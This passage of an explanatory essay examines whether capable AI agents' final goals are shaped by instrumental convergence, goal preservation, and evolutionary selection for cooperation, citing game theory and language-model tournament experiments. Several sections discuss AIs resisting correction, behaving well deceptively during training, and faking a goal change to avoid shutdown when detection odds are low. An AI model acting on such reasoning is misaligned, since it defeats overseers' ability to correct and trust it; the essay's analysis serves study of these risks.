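Thornley replies that the agent can keep its gap and follow a policy of never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it takes the album and loses nothing. He proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backward from them. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so if the pump for completeness fails, they don't show that an agent with gaps must satisfy those axioms either.

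Gustafsson and Thornley disagree partly because Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while Thornley is predicting what capable AIs will be like. Thornley's question is closer to whether the world corrects preferences, and here Gustafsson concedes that this pump is an implausible way to exploit anyone, because nothing forces the agent to go all the way round it. The exploiter might end up having only swapped an album for an egg. If an agent can avoid a loss without changing its preferences, the threat of that loss gives it little reason to change them.

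Bostrom makes a similar point about inconsistent beliefs, which leave an agent open to bets it is bound to lose. An agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, loses little by keeping some inconsistencies and saves the effort of removing them. Adam Elga and Gustafsson argue in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (2026) that agents can also be exploited if they treat unknown odds differently from known ones. If they are right, exploitation rules out more forms of preference than people had thought, but it still doesn't favour kind preferences over cruel ones.

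### Means that serve almost any goal

The need for resources seems more likely to matter, because it affects consistent agents too. In *The basic AI drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, improve themselves, and turn their goals into explicit utility functions. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present unless someone deliberately counteracted them.

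Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that a few things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, filing a tax return helps most people get what they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

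Even a modest goal can lead an agent to use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again, check that they meet the specification, and then verify those checks, using more resources each time to become slightly surer. If it can use those resources without giving up anything it cares about, it has no reason to stop. Likewise, an agent that cared only about the space around its home planet could still use material from distant stars to defend that space.

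These examples assume a very powerful agent that can get resources easily. Bostrom acknowledges that an agent with poor technology may find expansion not worth the effort, and that one arriving after its competitors may find nothing left to take. More intelligence isn't always worth having either. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

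None of this changes what an agent ultimately wants. The planter and the feller from the valley would still disagree about trees, and would now also be competing for the same money. Cooperation can be a useful means too, but as Armstrong noted, only while it serves the agent's purpose.

### Why agents protect the goals they have

Bostrom's list includes keeping one's present goals, which gives an agent a reason to resist having them corrected. Gandhi refuses the pill for this reason.

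The valley example shows how strong this motive can be. By the planter's present standard, becoming a feller would mean a loss of four trees a year, since it would fell two instead of planting two. The false belief about floods would cause the same loss, so the planter has as much reason to resist the new goal as to avoid the false belief. But whereas it avoids false beliefs by staying open to evidence, it protects its goal by shutting out whatever might change it.

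Bostrom thinks this motive is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine needn't preserve any particular body, so long as something with its goals carries on. We tend to think of survival as more basic because most of us want it for its own sake.

Trainers correct an AI by changing it, so a motive to avoid being changed could lead an AI that understands its situation to behave well deceptively, as Ngo and colleagues warned. The better the AI can foresee and prevent changes, the harder it is to correct. Nearly the opposite happens with beliefs, since a more capable agent usually finds its mistakes sooner.

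An agent's motive to preserve its goals would also protect humane values if the agent already had them. It preserves whatever goals the agent has by the time it can defend them, which makes earlier influences on those goals more important.

Bostrom gives exceptions for agents that need to win others' trust or save storage, but there are others. An agent might want to become compassionate, for example, and change itself accordingly. People do something similar when they decide to have a child. They may not be fond of children, but they expect to love this one for its own sake. In these cases, though, the agent uses its present goals to decide which change is worth making.

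### How strong is the pull toward power?

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As a simple example, suppose an agent is at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, *w*. The right path leads to a second fork, where the agent can choose among *x*, *y* and *z*. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution.

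The agent knows its own rewards and heads for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states has a 1/4 chance of being that one, and three of them are on the right, so going right is the best choice with probability 3/4. If the right path led to *n* end states and the left path still led to one, the probability would be *n*/(*n* + 1). If going left means being switched off and going right means staying on, staying on is the best choice for most of the goals we might draw.

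This calculation doesn't assume that the agent likes power or survival. Each agent's goal is drawn before it chooses a path, so the calculation doesn't explain where goals come from. It finds the best path for a given goal and does nothing to change the goal. A quarter of the agents drawn want *w* most, and they lose nothing by going left.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks how much of Bostrom's list follows if an agent's desires are random. He first separates what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars might help him get what he wants, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to gather resources or improve itself.

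Gallow proves that in a single choice between two acts, random desires are just as likely to favour either one. If a die picks *x*, *y* or *z* at the second fork, going right beats going left only if the average of those three rewards is higher than the reward for *w*. The probability of that is 1/2 if the distribution of rewards is symmetrical. The agent's advantage from going right therefore came entirely from being able to make the second choice itself.

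Gallow does find a bias toward acts that leave an agent more choices later, and toward keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected. He also finds a bias toward acts that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others. The coin toss's expected value is an average of two rewards, so it is very high less often than the value of a certain outcome. If the rewards are normally distributed, the coin toss is the best choice about 30% of the time and each certain outcome about 35%.

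Gallow finds no bias toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such. Self-improvement might even leave more to chance, since an agent can't easily foresee what it would choose with a better mind. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines would probably lead to catastrophe.

He also points out that many formal treatments, including the one by Turner and colleagues, describe outcomes without recording which choice led to them, so they leave out agents that care how they reach an outcome. We can add such preferences to the first version of the fork by giving the agent a random liking or dislike for each path, drawn from the same normal distribution as its rewards for the end states. The probability that going right is best then falls from 75% to about 67%, so keeping options open is still favoured,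 but less strongly.

Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) narrows the claim in another way. Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that the idea may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a fortune and a parliamentary majority each make some things possible that the other doesn't. He thinks the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

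Gallow therefore shortens the list of means that random goals favour, and Tarsney narrows the set of agents for which a preference for power is easy to predict. Neither result makes humane goals more likely. On Tarsney's account, the prediction is most useful for the agents that people would find hardest to correct.

### Whether a capable agent would care only about results

The case for seeking power is strongest if an agent cares only about how the world ends up. Byrnes discussed in 2025 whether advanced AIs would be like this. He calls a preference consequentialist if it concerns the state of the world after a course of action is over, especially long after. Wanting to be a good friend isn't consequentialist, because it concerns how one behaves along the way. Byrnes expects a superintelligent AI to have some consequentialist preferences, since wanting ambitious things to happen is the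 best way to accomplish them, but he thinks it could have other preferences too.

One argument against Byrnes is that an agent's consequentialist preferences would override its other preferences as it reflected. He thinks this is probably wrong. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend can put all their intelligence into it, but people who make the argument sometimes picture the other preferences as rules that an AI follows grudgingly while it looks for loopholes.

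A reader raised a better objection, about AIs that build successors. An AI that is averse to committing murder itself needn't give its successor the same aversion, since the successor's murders wouldn't be its own. But an AI that wants more people to be alive will want its successor to work for that too. Preferences about one's own conduct would therefore need some extra mechanism to be passed on to each successor.

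Byrnes offered an intermediate case in reply. An AI that wants a certain person to end up with power might lock that person away, seize power itself and hand it over later. An AI that wants the person to have power continuously can't do this, and it has a reason to build successors with the same preference. A preference can therefore outlast changes to the agent without being only about the distant future.

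If the reader is right, building successors favours final goals about the world over rules for the agent's own conduct. But a wish for more paperclips passes to a successor as easily as a wish for more living people. Restraints that would hold back an agent with bad aims, such as a refusal to kill, could be harder to pass on than the aims themselves.

### How a means can become an end

There is still a way for usefulness to affect final goals. People who start out wanting money for what it buys sometimes end up wanting money, and something similar can happen in reinforcement learning. Many learning agents keep an estimate *V* of how much reward to expect from each situation. After moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ and receiving a reward *r*, the agent adjusts its estimate by the rule

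*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)],

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how fast it learns.

Suppose the only reward is 1 for getting bread, a coin always buys bread, and α is 1/2. The agent's estimate for having a coin starts at 0 and rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. If the agent chooses its actions by these estimates, it will work to get coins without having to think about bread.

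If the baker then closes and coins no longer buy anything, the estimate halves each time the agent tries to spend one, from 0.875 to about 0.44 and then to about 0.22. The agent still treats coins as a means, and experience corrects the estimate. But if learning stopped before the baker closed, nothing reduces the estimate, and the agent keeps collecting coins. Similarly, the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained went out of their way for keys they could no longer use.

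An agent that wants survival and power as means may be especially prone to start wanting them for their own sake. A coin is no longer useful once the baker closes, but survival and power are useful in nearly every situation an agent meets. Training therefore contains few cases where wanting them for their own sake gives a worse result than wanting them as means. An agent that comes to want power for its own sake will also have a reason to protect that goal from correction.

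This is only a possibility, and it doesn't follow from the usefulness of power alone. An agent that can plan will already seek power whenever power helps. Wanting power for its own sake adds nothing in those cases and does harm in the rest. Suppose the planter could save the whole forest by shutting itself down. It would do so if it valued its survival only as a means, but if it had also come to value survival for its own sake, it may keep running and let the forest die. By the planter's original standard, acquiring the second goal was a mistake, so a planter that foresaw the change would try to prevent it.

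The British philosopher Nick Land makes a much stronger claim in a blog post, *Against Orthogonality* (2013). He treats Omohundro's drives as the real final goals of an intelligent agent, and he rejects the idea that a highly intelligent machine could stay devoted to something like paperclips. In his view, every final value in nature began as a means to some other end and grew beyond that role. He also argues that an intelligence directed at improving itself will outcompete one that serves any other goal.

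Land's claim about nature is partly right. Evolution kept the desires for food, sex and status because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, and people now want all three for their own sake. But selection produced these desires over many generations, and it produced love of one's children and curiosity as well as ambition. This history doesn't show that an agent with a settled goal will exchange it for a means to that goal.

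The argument from self-improvement has a similar gap. A machine that wants paperclips also has a reason to become more intelligent, and can keep investing in intelligence as long as it expects this to produce more paperclips eventually. It behaves differently from Land's machine only when it starts spending resources on paperclips. That could put it at a disadvantage against a rival that never stops investing in intelligence. But losing to a rival would remove the machine without changing its goal, and if it had no rivals, it would have no reason to give up paperclips.

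Even if Land were right, the goals that prevailed would be intelligence, power and survival. An agent that wanted these for their own sake would have a reason to look after people who could help or threaten it, but that reason would not extend to anyone else.

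## When does selection favour agents that care about others?

An agent that wants only money or power has a reason to treat people well only while it depends on them. Economists and biologists have studied whether dealing with others can leave agents who care about them for their own sake better off than agents who don't. If so, selection would act on final goals and might push some of them in a humane direction.

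### Cooperation between selfish farmers

Suppose two farmers share a flood bank, and each decides separately every spring whether to help repair it. Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. They call helping "cooperating" and staying at home "defecting". Each farmer's payoff depends on both decisions:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer cooperates | 3 | 0 |
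| Farmer defects | 5 | 1 |

A farmer who cares only about this payoff does better by staying at home, whether the neighbour helps (5 instead of 3) or stays at home (1 instead of 0). The neighbour is in the same position, so both stay at home and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if they both helped.

This changes if they expect to go on being neighbours. Suppose each farmer helps every year until the other fails to, and after that never helps again. Let δ be the weight a farmer gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, which might simply be the chance that neither of them moves away. Cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well if

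3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With δ at 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. With δ at 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated game against one another for these same payoffs. He described the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). A short program called tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, won a tournament of 14 entries. It then won a second tournament of 62 entries, whose entrants knew the results of the first. Tit for tat can never outscore its partner in a match, but it won overall because it scored fairly well with nearly every program. Axelrod also ran a simulation in which higher-scoring programs left more copies. A program that exploited others spread at first but dwindled once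 its exploitable partners had died out.

These calculations don't require a farmer to wish his neighbour well. If a farmer who cares only about his own payoff learns that he will sell his farm in the autumn, his δ falls to 0 and he stays at home. A farmer who cared enough about the neighbour would still help. If he counts each point for the neighbour as worth *a* points to himself, helping a cooperative neighbour is worth 3 + 3*a* to him and staying at home is worth 5, so he helps even in his last spring if *a* is at least 2/3. The two kinds of farmer may behave identically for decades, and during that time they earn the same payoffs, so selection favours neither.

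### Many stable bargains

Repeated dealings don't single out fair cooperation either. According to the folk theorem in game theory, a repeated game has a great many equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can do better by changing only its own. If the players give enough weight to the future, they can sustain any achievable average payoffs that leave each of them with more than it could secure against hostile partners, which is 1 in the farmers' case.

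Suppose one farmer helps only every other year and expects the neighbour to help every year, and if either breaks this arrangement, neither ever helps again. The first farmer averages (5 + 3)/2 = 4 points a year and the neighbour (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. The neighbour has good reason to resent this, but 1.5 is still better than the 1 point a year each gets when neither helps, and with δ at 0.9 neither farmer can gain by breaking the arrangement. It is also an equilibrium for both to stay at home every year. Two farmers may also cooperate perfectly to divert the flood onto a third.

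The theory implies only that threats of punishment can sustain very different arrangements. Agents' history and expectations affect which one they reach, and researchers have begun to study this experimentally in AI agents.

### When preferences themselves evolve

Economists study whether selection can change what agents want by separating an agent's preferences from its material payoff. The agent chooses according to its preferences, but its payoff determines how many successors it leaves. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) traces this approach to Robert Frank and to a 1992 paper on reciprocal behaviour by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari.

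A desire for revenge can leave someone better off when others can see it, even though acting on it costs money. Suppose one trader would spend £10 to punish anyone who cheated him of £50. A purely selfish trader wouldn't, since punishing the cheat doesn't recover the £50. If customers can tell the two apart, they cheat only the selfish one, so the vengeful one never has to spend the £10. If they can't, they cheat both, and the vengeful trader ends up £10 poorer than the selfish one.

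When preferences are visible, which ones selection favours depends on the situation. Alger gives the example of two people who fish in the same lake. Someone who puts in effort *x* while the other puts in *y* gets a payoff of (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*², so each person's fishing makes the other's less worthwhile. If both care only about their own payoff, each chooses an effort of 4 and gets 16. Suppose instead that one of them is spiteful, and subtracts half of the other's payoff from his own when deciding how much to fish. He fishes harder, at about 4.52. The other sees that he is spiteful and cuts back to about 3.87. The spiteful fisher's payoff rises to just over 16.02, so a few spiteful people can spread through a population of selfish ones. But when two spiteful people share the lake, they get only about 14.8 each.

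Alger shows that selection instead favours some altruism where one person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in teamwork, because a partner who visibly cares about the other then draws more effort from them. In the lake, the stable preference gives the other person's payoff a weight of −0.2. If each person's effort raised the return on the other's by as much as it lowers it in the lake, the stable weight would be about +0.33. She suggests that whale hunting, where teamwork matters, may have favoured more generosity within families than farming did.

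If nobody can see anyone's preferences and partners meet at random, both spite and altruism lose this advantage because neither changes how the other person behaves. People who maximise their own payoff then do best.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya compared visible and hidden preferences more generally in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They found that when agents can see each other's preferences perfectly, only efficient outcomes are stable, which rules out mutual defection in the farmers' game. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome has to be an equilibrium in material payoffs, and mutual defection is the only such equilibrium in a single round of the farmers' game.

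Dekel and colleagues' result for visible preferences seems to conflict with Alger's spiteful fishers, who make each other poorer, mainly because the two models allow different preferences. Alger's fishers can differ only in how much weight they give the other's payoff. Dekel and colleagues allowed any preferences, including ones that let newcomers cooperate among themselves while treating everyone else as before. Such newcomers can displace a population stuck in a wasteful outcome, even if they aren't kind to anyone outside their group.

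Dekel and colleagues found that mutual defection can become unstable if agents sometimes get a perfect view of a partner's preferences, however rarely. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that this depends on how accurate that view is. If agents get only an almost uninformative hint, mutual defection stays stable no matter how often they get it.

### Meeting one's own kind

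Concern for others can spread even when preferences are completely hidden, provided that agents with the same preferences meet more often than chance would bring them together. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, worked out which preferences then survive. They placed almost no restrictions on what agents might want, and arrived at a preference with two parts. Let *w*(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff for doing *x* when one's partner does *y*. The agent chooses *x* to maximise

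(1 − *k*) × *w*(*x*, *y*) + *k* × *w*(*x*, *x*).

The first part is the agent's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does. This resembles Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only in ways you could want everyone to act. The agent's degree of morality, *k*, ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent is entirely selfish, and at 1 it considers only what would happen if everyone did the same.

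Alger and Weibull found that selection favours a *k* equal to the degree to which like meets like. They measure this as the chance that an agent with a rare trait meets another agent with it, minus the chance that an agent without it does. In the 2012 version of *Homo Moralis*, they calculate that this is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings if each child takes after one parent at random. They also calculate that it is 1/5 for business partners if business schools teach different values and a fifth of graduates go into partnership with a schoolmate, while the rest find partners at random.

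If a few newcomers do *z* in a population where everyone else does *x*, and they meet their own kind with probability σ, their average payoff is (1 − σ)*w*(*z*, *x*) + σ*w*(*z*, *z*). The two numbers match because an agent with *k* = σ already tries to maximise this payoff when its partner does *x*. If everyone in the population is such an agent, *x* already maximises it, so newcomers who do anything else can at most equal the residents' average payoff.

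In the farmers' game, a farmer who faces a cooperative neighbour values cooperating at (1 − *k*) × 3 + *k* × 3 = 3 and defecting at (1 − *k*) × 5 + *k* × 1 = 5 − 4*k*. Cooperating is therefore a best reply to a cooperator only if *k* is at least 0.5. The threshold and the arithmetic are the same as in the repeated game, although a defector there gains now but faces mutual defection later, while a rare defector here gains from meeting cooperators but loses by meeting other defectors.

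The threshold of 0.5 assumes that each farmer either always helps or never does. If farmers can also choose at random, for example by rolling a die, they always help only when *k* is at least 2/3, and when *k* is 0.5 they help two-thirds of the time. A small chance of defecting does little harm even if everyone adopts it, since the farmers will rarely both stay at home in the same year. If each defects with a small probability *p*, their average payoff falls by about *p*, but a farmer who does so alone gains about 2*p*.

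If partners meet entirely at random, σ is 0, and so is the favoured *k*. The second part of the formula then disappears, and the agent defects every time. With these payoffs and random devices allowed, an agent whose *k* is 0.2 also defects every time. Its concern for what would happen if everyone did the same is too weak to affect what it does, so in this game it earns exactly what a selfish agent earns.

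Even a high *k* isn't the same as caring about other people. Alger and Weibull give an example that the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested. In one country, everyone makes the same move and gets a small payoff, say 0.5. If a visitor makes the other move, the visitor gets 1 and the local person gets 2. A selfish visitor therefore makes the other move. A visitor with *k* = 1 follows whatever mixture of moves would be best if everyone followed it, which means making the usual move 60% of the time. The local person then averages 1.1, less than the 2 they get with the selfish visitor.

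Later work disputes which preference selection favours. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main result and repairs it, but the repaired result fails if equilibria can involve randomising or partners playing different roles. With randomising allowed, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Alger's review had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together. In that game, altruists can get stuck hunting the stag only some of the time, and newcomers who always hunt it do better. The dispute matters less for whether selection can act on goals, since both candidate preferences involve more than an agent's own payoff.

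A more basic objection is that such models usually place an artificial restriction on what agents can do. As DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton point out in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, agents must play an equilibrium of the game as their own preferences define it. An agent could instead follow a rule that has it act like an altruist exactly when doing so benefits it. If such rules are possible and following them carries no penalty, selection may produce helpful behaviour without producing agents who care about others.

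### Dispositions that others can detect

Philosophers have used a similar argument to show that even a self-interested agent would choose to have a conscience. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser chooses whatever it expects to serve it best in each case. A constrained maximiser cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate, even when it could get away with defecting. Gauthier thought people are "translucent", meaning others can detect their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. A constrained maximiser would then get offers of cooperation that a straightforward maximiser misses.

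With the farmers' payoffs, whether the constrained disposition spreads depends on how well agents detect each other's dispositions. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers, and that two of them recognise each other 80% of the time when they meet. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one 20% of the time, gaining 5 and leaving it with 0. In all other meetings, both sides defect. The constrained maximisers then average 1.7 and the straightforward ones 1.4, so the constrained disposition spreads. But if the straightforward maximisers learn to fool constrained ones more than 32% of the time, they do better. At 40%, for example, they average 1.8 and the constrained maximisers 1.6.

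Constrained maximisers also have more trouble spreading when they are rare than persisting once they are common. If they make up only a tenth of the population, they seldom meet one another and have many more chances to be fooled. They then do better only if impostors succeed less than about 12% of the time.

Frank, an economist, gave the argument a psychological basis in *Passions within Reason* (1988). He proposed that emotions such as guilt and sympathy hold people to their promises, and that involuntary signs such as blushing reveal these emotions to others. People who only calculate their own advantage lack these emotions and find the signs hard to fake. Frank expected honest people and cheats to coexist. Where nearly everyone is honest, checking each other's honesty is a waste of effort, and once people stop checking, cheats do well again.

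The obvious objection is that an agent does even better by faking concern for others than by having it. An impostor gets the same offers of cooperation and can also defect whenever that benefits it. Many harmless flies, for example, get some protection from looking like wasps. The argument therefore works only if faking concern does an agent more harm than good. This is plausible for people, because few of us can control our faces well. But a machine that composes every word it produces can fake concern easily, unless someone can check its motives in another way.

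### Agents that can read each other's code

Computer programs can in principle offer better evidence than a blush. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. Suppose both farmers submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. The programs match, so they cooperate and each farmer gets 3. If one farmer submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the farmer who switched gets at most 1. Neither farmer can gain by switching, so the programs cooperate even though they play only once.

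The rule is brittle, since a stray space in one program would make both defect. Comparing programs also allows nearly as many bargains as repeated play does. For example, the farmers could submit two different programs, each of which checks that the other is its intended partner and defects if it isn't. If both checks pass, the first program cooperates and the second defects half the time at random. The first farmer then averages 1.5 and the second 4, as in the one-sided arrangement above, and neither can do better by changing only their own program.

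Tennenholtz's farmers can be entirely selfish, because their programs commit them to an action rather than a goal. Reading an agent's program would create selection pressure on its final goals only if readers could find those goals in the program and the agent kept running the version they had read. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, and someone who has all of them may still be unable to tell what its goals are.

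### An AI that rewrites its own goals to be trusted

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers what an AI might do if others could see its goals. In its example, an AI wants only paperclips, and its programmers are thinking of switching it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but they know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes. Later it adds the welfare of humanity for the same reason, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check its goals. It expects this to produce more paperclips than being switched off would.

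Miller and colleagues argue that an agent that wants paperclips can sometimes get more of them by changing its goal, because other agents respond to the goal itself and not only to what the agent does. They expect an AI to change its goal only if doing so serves the old one better, which will usually require that the AI cares how others treat it and that others can at least partly see its goals.

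This extends Bostrom's point that an agent may come to value keeping promises because its partners demand it. Miller and colleagues use it against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, in which almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal in *any* environment. A more intelligent AI may understand better which goals would win it allies, so its intelligence would affect which goals it ends up with. They don't dispute the weaker form, in which each combination is possible in *some* environment, and they say nothing in their analysis weakens the case for worrying about advanced AI.

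The AI would still achieve more of its original goal if it could fake the change. Suppose it could make 1,000 paperclips if it kept its goal and nobody noticed, 500 if it really changed, and none if people caught it faking and switched it off. If they catch a fake with probability *c*, faking yields 1,000 × (1 − *c*) paperclips on average, so a real change is better only when *c* is above 0.5. If the AI becomes better at deception, or its overseers become worse at detecting it, *c* may fall below 0.5, and faking would then be the better choice.

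An AI could also fake a change of goal more elaborately, by sincerely adopting the new goal but hiding a virus that later restores the old one. The changed AI would then have a reason to look for the virus and destroy it, because returning to the old goal would be a disaster by its new values. Miller and colleagues expect many AIs to take such precautions. But partners who know that the virus is possible will trust even a sincere change less, which reduces the reward for making one.

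A need for trust doesn't always favour honesty either. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that must defend a castle, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows that the castle is strong will leave, one who knows that it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. If the AI can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker will infer from silence that the castle is weak and destroy it. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, its announcements carry no information and the attacker will always raid the fields, which the AI may prefer. The same reasoning could lead an AI to acquire a taste for revenge, or to refuse less than 80% of anything it has to share.

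Repeated changes can also take an agent far from its original goal. In another of their examples, an AI that wants paperclips allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks, and each adopts half of the other's goal. They then meet a more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Judged by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they can make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so both agree. The first AI now hates paperclips, though each change seemed worthwhile at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could guard against this by refusing any later change that would make things worse by the standard of its original goal. They add that partners will trust an agent less if its earlier goals have made its present ones easier to change, because it could then easily drop the goal it adopted to win them over.

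### How these pressures fare on the four tests

The four tests give different results for each kind of pressure:

| | Acts on final goals? | What does it favour? | Lasts as the agent grows stronger? | Humane values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | No | Any bargain better than mutual defection | Only while others can punish it | Not by themselves |
| Like meeting like | Yes, if goals affect behaviour | Concern in proportion to how often like meets like | Yes, if the pattern of meetings lasts | In part, among those who meet |
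| Detectable dispositions | Yes, if hard to fake | Whatever earns better treatment, including spite | Only while fakes fail and others matter | Sometimes |
| Rewriting goals for trust | Yes, if others can check | Goals that win over useful or dangerous partners | Not once it can ignore them | Only if those partners want them |

Miller and colleagues expect that an AI would keep its goals if it quickly became the most powerful agent, although it might still behave well in case it later met an equal. They think that if many evenly matched AIs were struggling to survive, the pressure could become so strong that each would give up almost everything it wanted in order to influence the others.

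When agents tend to meet others like themselves, the resulting selection pressure to care about others doesn't depend on anyone being able to punish or inspect the agent, so greater strength doesn't remove it. But it only favours concern for those the agent tends to meet. Thousands of copies of one AI that dealt mainly with each other would nearly always meet their own kind, so by Alger and Weibull's reasoning, selection would favour a high degree of morality among the copies, but not the same concern in their dealings with people.

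Alger and Weibull expect a similar division within a single person. If someone deals with relatives at home and strangers at a market, selection favours a separate degree of morality for each setting, so the same person can be generous at home and quite selfish at the market. This resembles how people behave, but it falls well short of concern for everyone.

The weak get some protection in this model. Alger and Weibull allow one partner to turn out rich and the other poor, provided that nobody knows beforehand which will be which. Selection then favours the preferences that would serve an agent best before it learned its own position. A rich farmer might help a poor one, for example, because their fortunes could easily have been reversed. The argument doesn't extend to the farmer's cattle, because he could never have been one of them.

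## What happens when AI agents are placed where cooperation pays?

Researchers can test parts of this theory with language models. They describe the rules of the farmers' game and the moves so far in the model's prompt, the text it responds to, and the model plays for points. Several groups have also let high-scoring players leave more copies of themselves. These experiments show whether cooperation spreads when it earns more points, but what they imply about final goals depends on what the players pass on to their copies.

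### Players that never change

An early study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), involved no selection. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never again cooperated with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. But when the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in the third round.

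The hint changed GPT-4's strategy by changing what it had reason to believe about its partner. An agent that cared only about its own points could have reacted the same way, since a partner who defected by accident may still be worth cooperating with. So the change in strategy doesn't show that its final goals changed. In another version, the researchers told GPT-4 exactly what the program would do, and GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points.

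Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, added selection. They ran seven tournaments with the same payoffs as the farmers' game, most of them between two language models and ten classic programs such as tit for tat. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models knew this. These tournaments started with two copies of each player, and high scorers got more copies in the next phase. Selection therefore changed the number of copies of each model, but not the models' prompts or weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

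In the farmers' game, cooperation can benefit a selfish player only if δ, the chance of another round, is at least 0.5. A 10% chance of ending after each round makes δ 0.9, and a 75% chance makes it 0.25. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash closely matched this pattern, cooperating in 85% of its moves in the 10% tournament and 2% in the 75% tournament, where it grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88% of its moves in the 10% tournament and 96% in the 75% tournament, where it had died out by the third of five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the final player counts may partly reflect luck.

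Whether newer models cooperate depends on the rules in much the same way. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games. Scores were scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 when they played each game once, and 0.59 when they kept the same partners and had an 80% chance of another round. In a simulation where users switched to whichever models scored best, the average rose to 0.99 in the repeated games and fell to 0.02 in the games played once.

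Selection among fixed models produced almost complete cooperation in the repeated games, although the prompts told every model to maximise its own points. When the models explained why they cooperated, they mostly cited their own gain. Cooperation was much weaker, averaging 0.32 at best, when partners changed every round and could only look up each other's records. In those games, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

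### Strategies that pass to the next generation

In other experiments, agents inherit written strategies. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used a donor game with 12 agents, who each started with 10 units. In every round, half of the agents could give some of their units to a partner, who received twice as much. No two agents met more than once, so giving could benefit an agent only by earning it a good reputation. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'.

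Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five runs with GPT-4o. The Claude runs were sensitive to how they started. The three in which cooperation grew began with average donations of 50%, 53% and 54%, while the other two began with 44% and 47%. Selection acted on the strategies in the prompts, but the goal stayed the same because the instructions told every agent to finish with as many units as possible.

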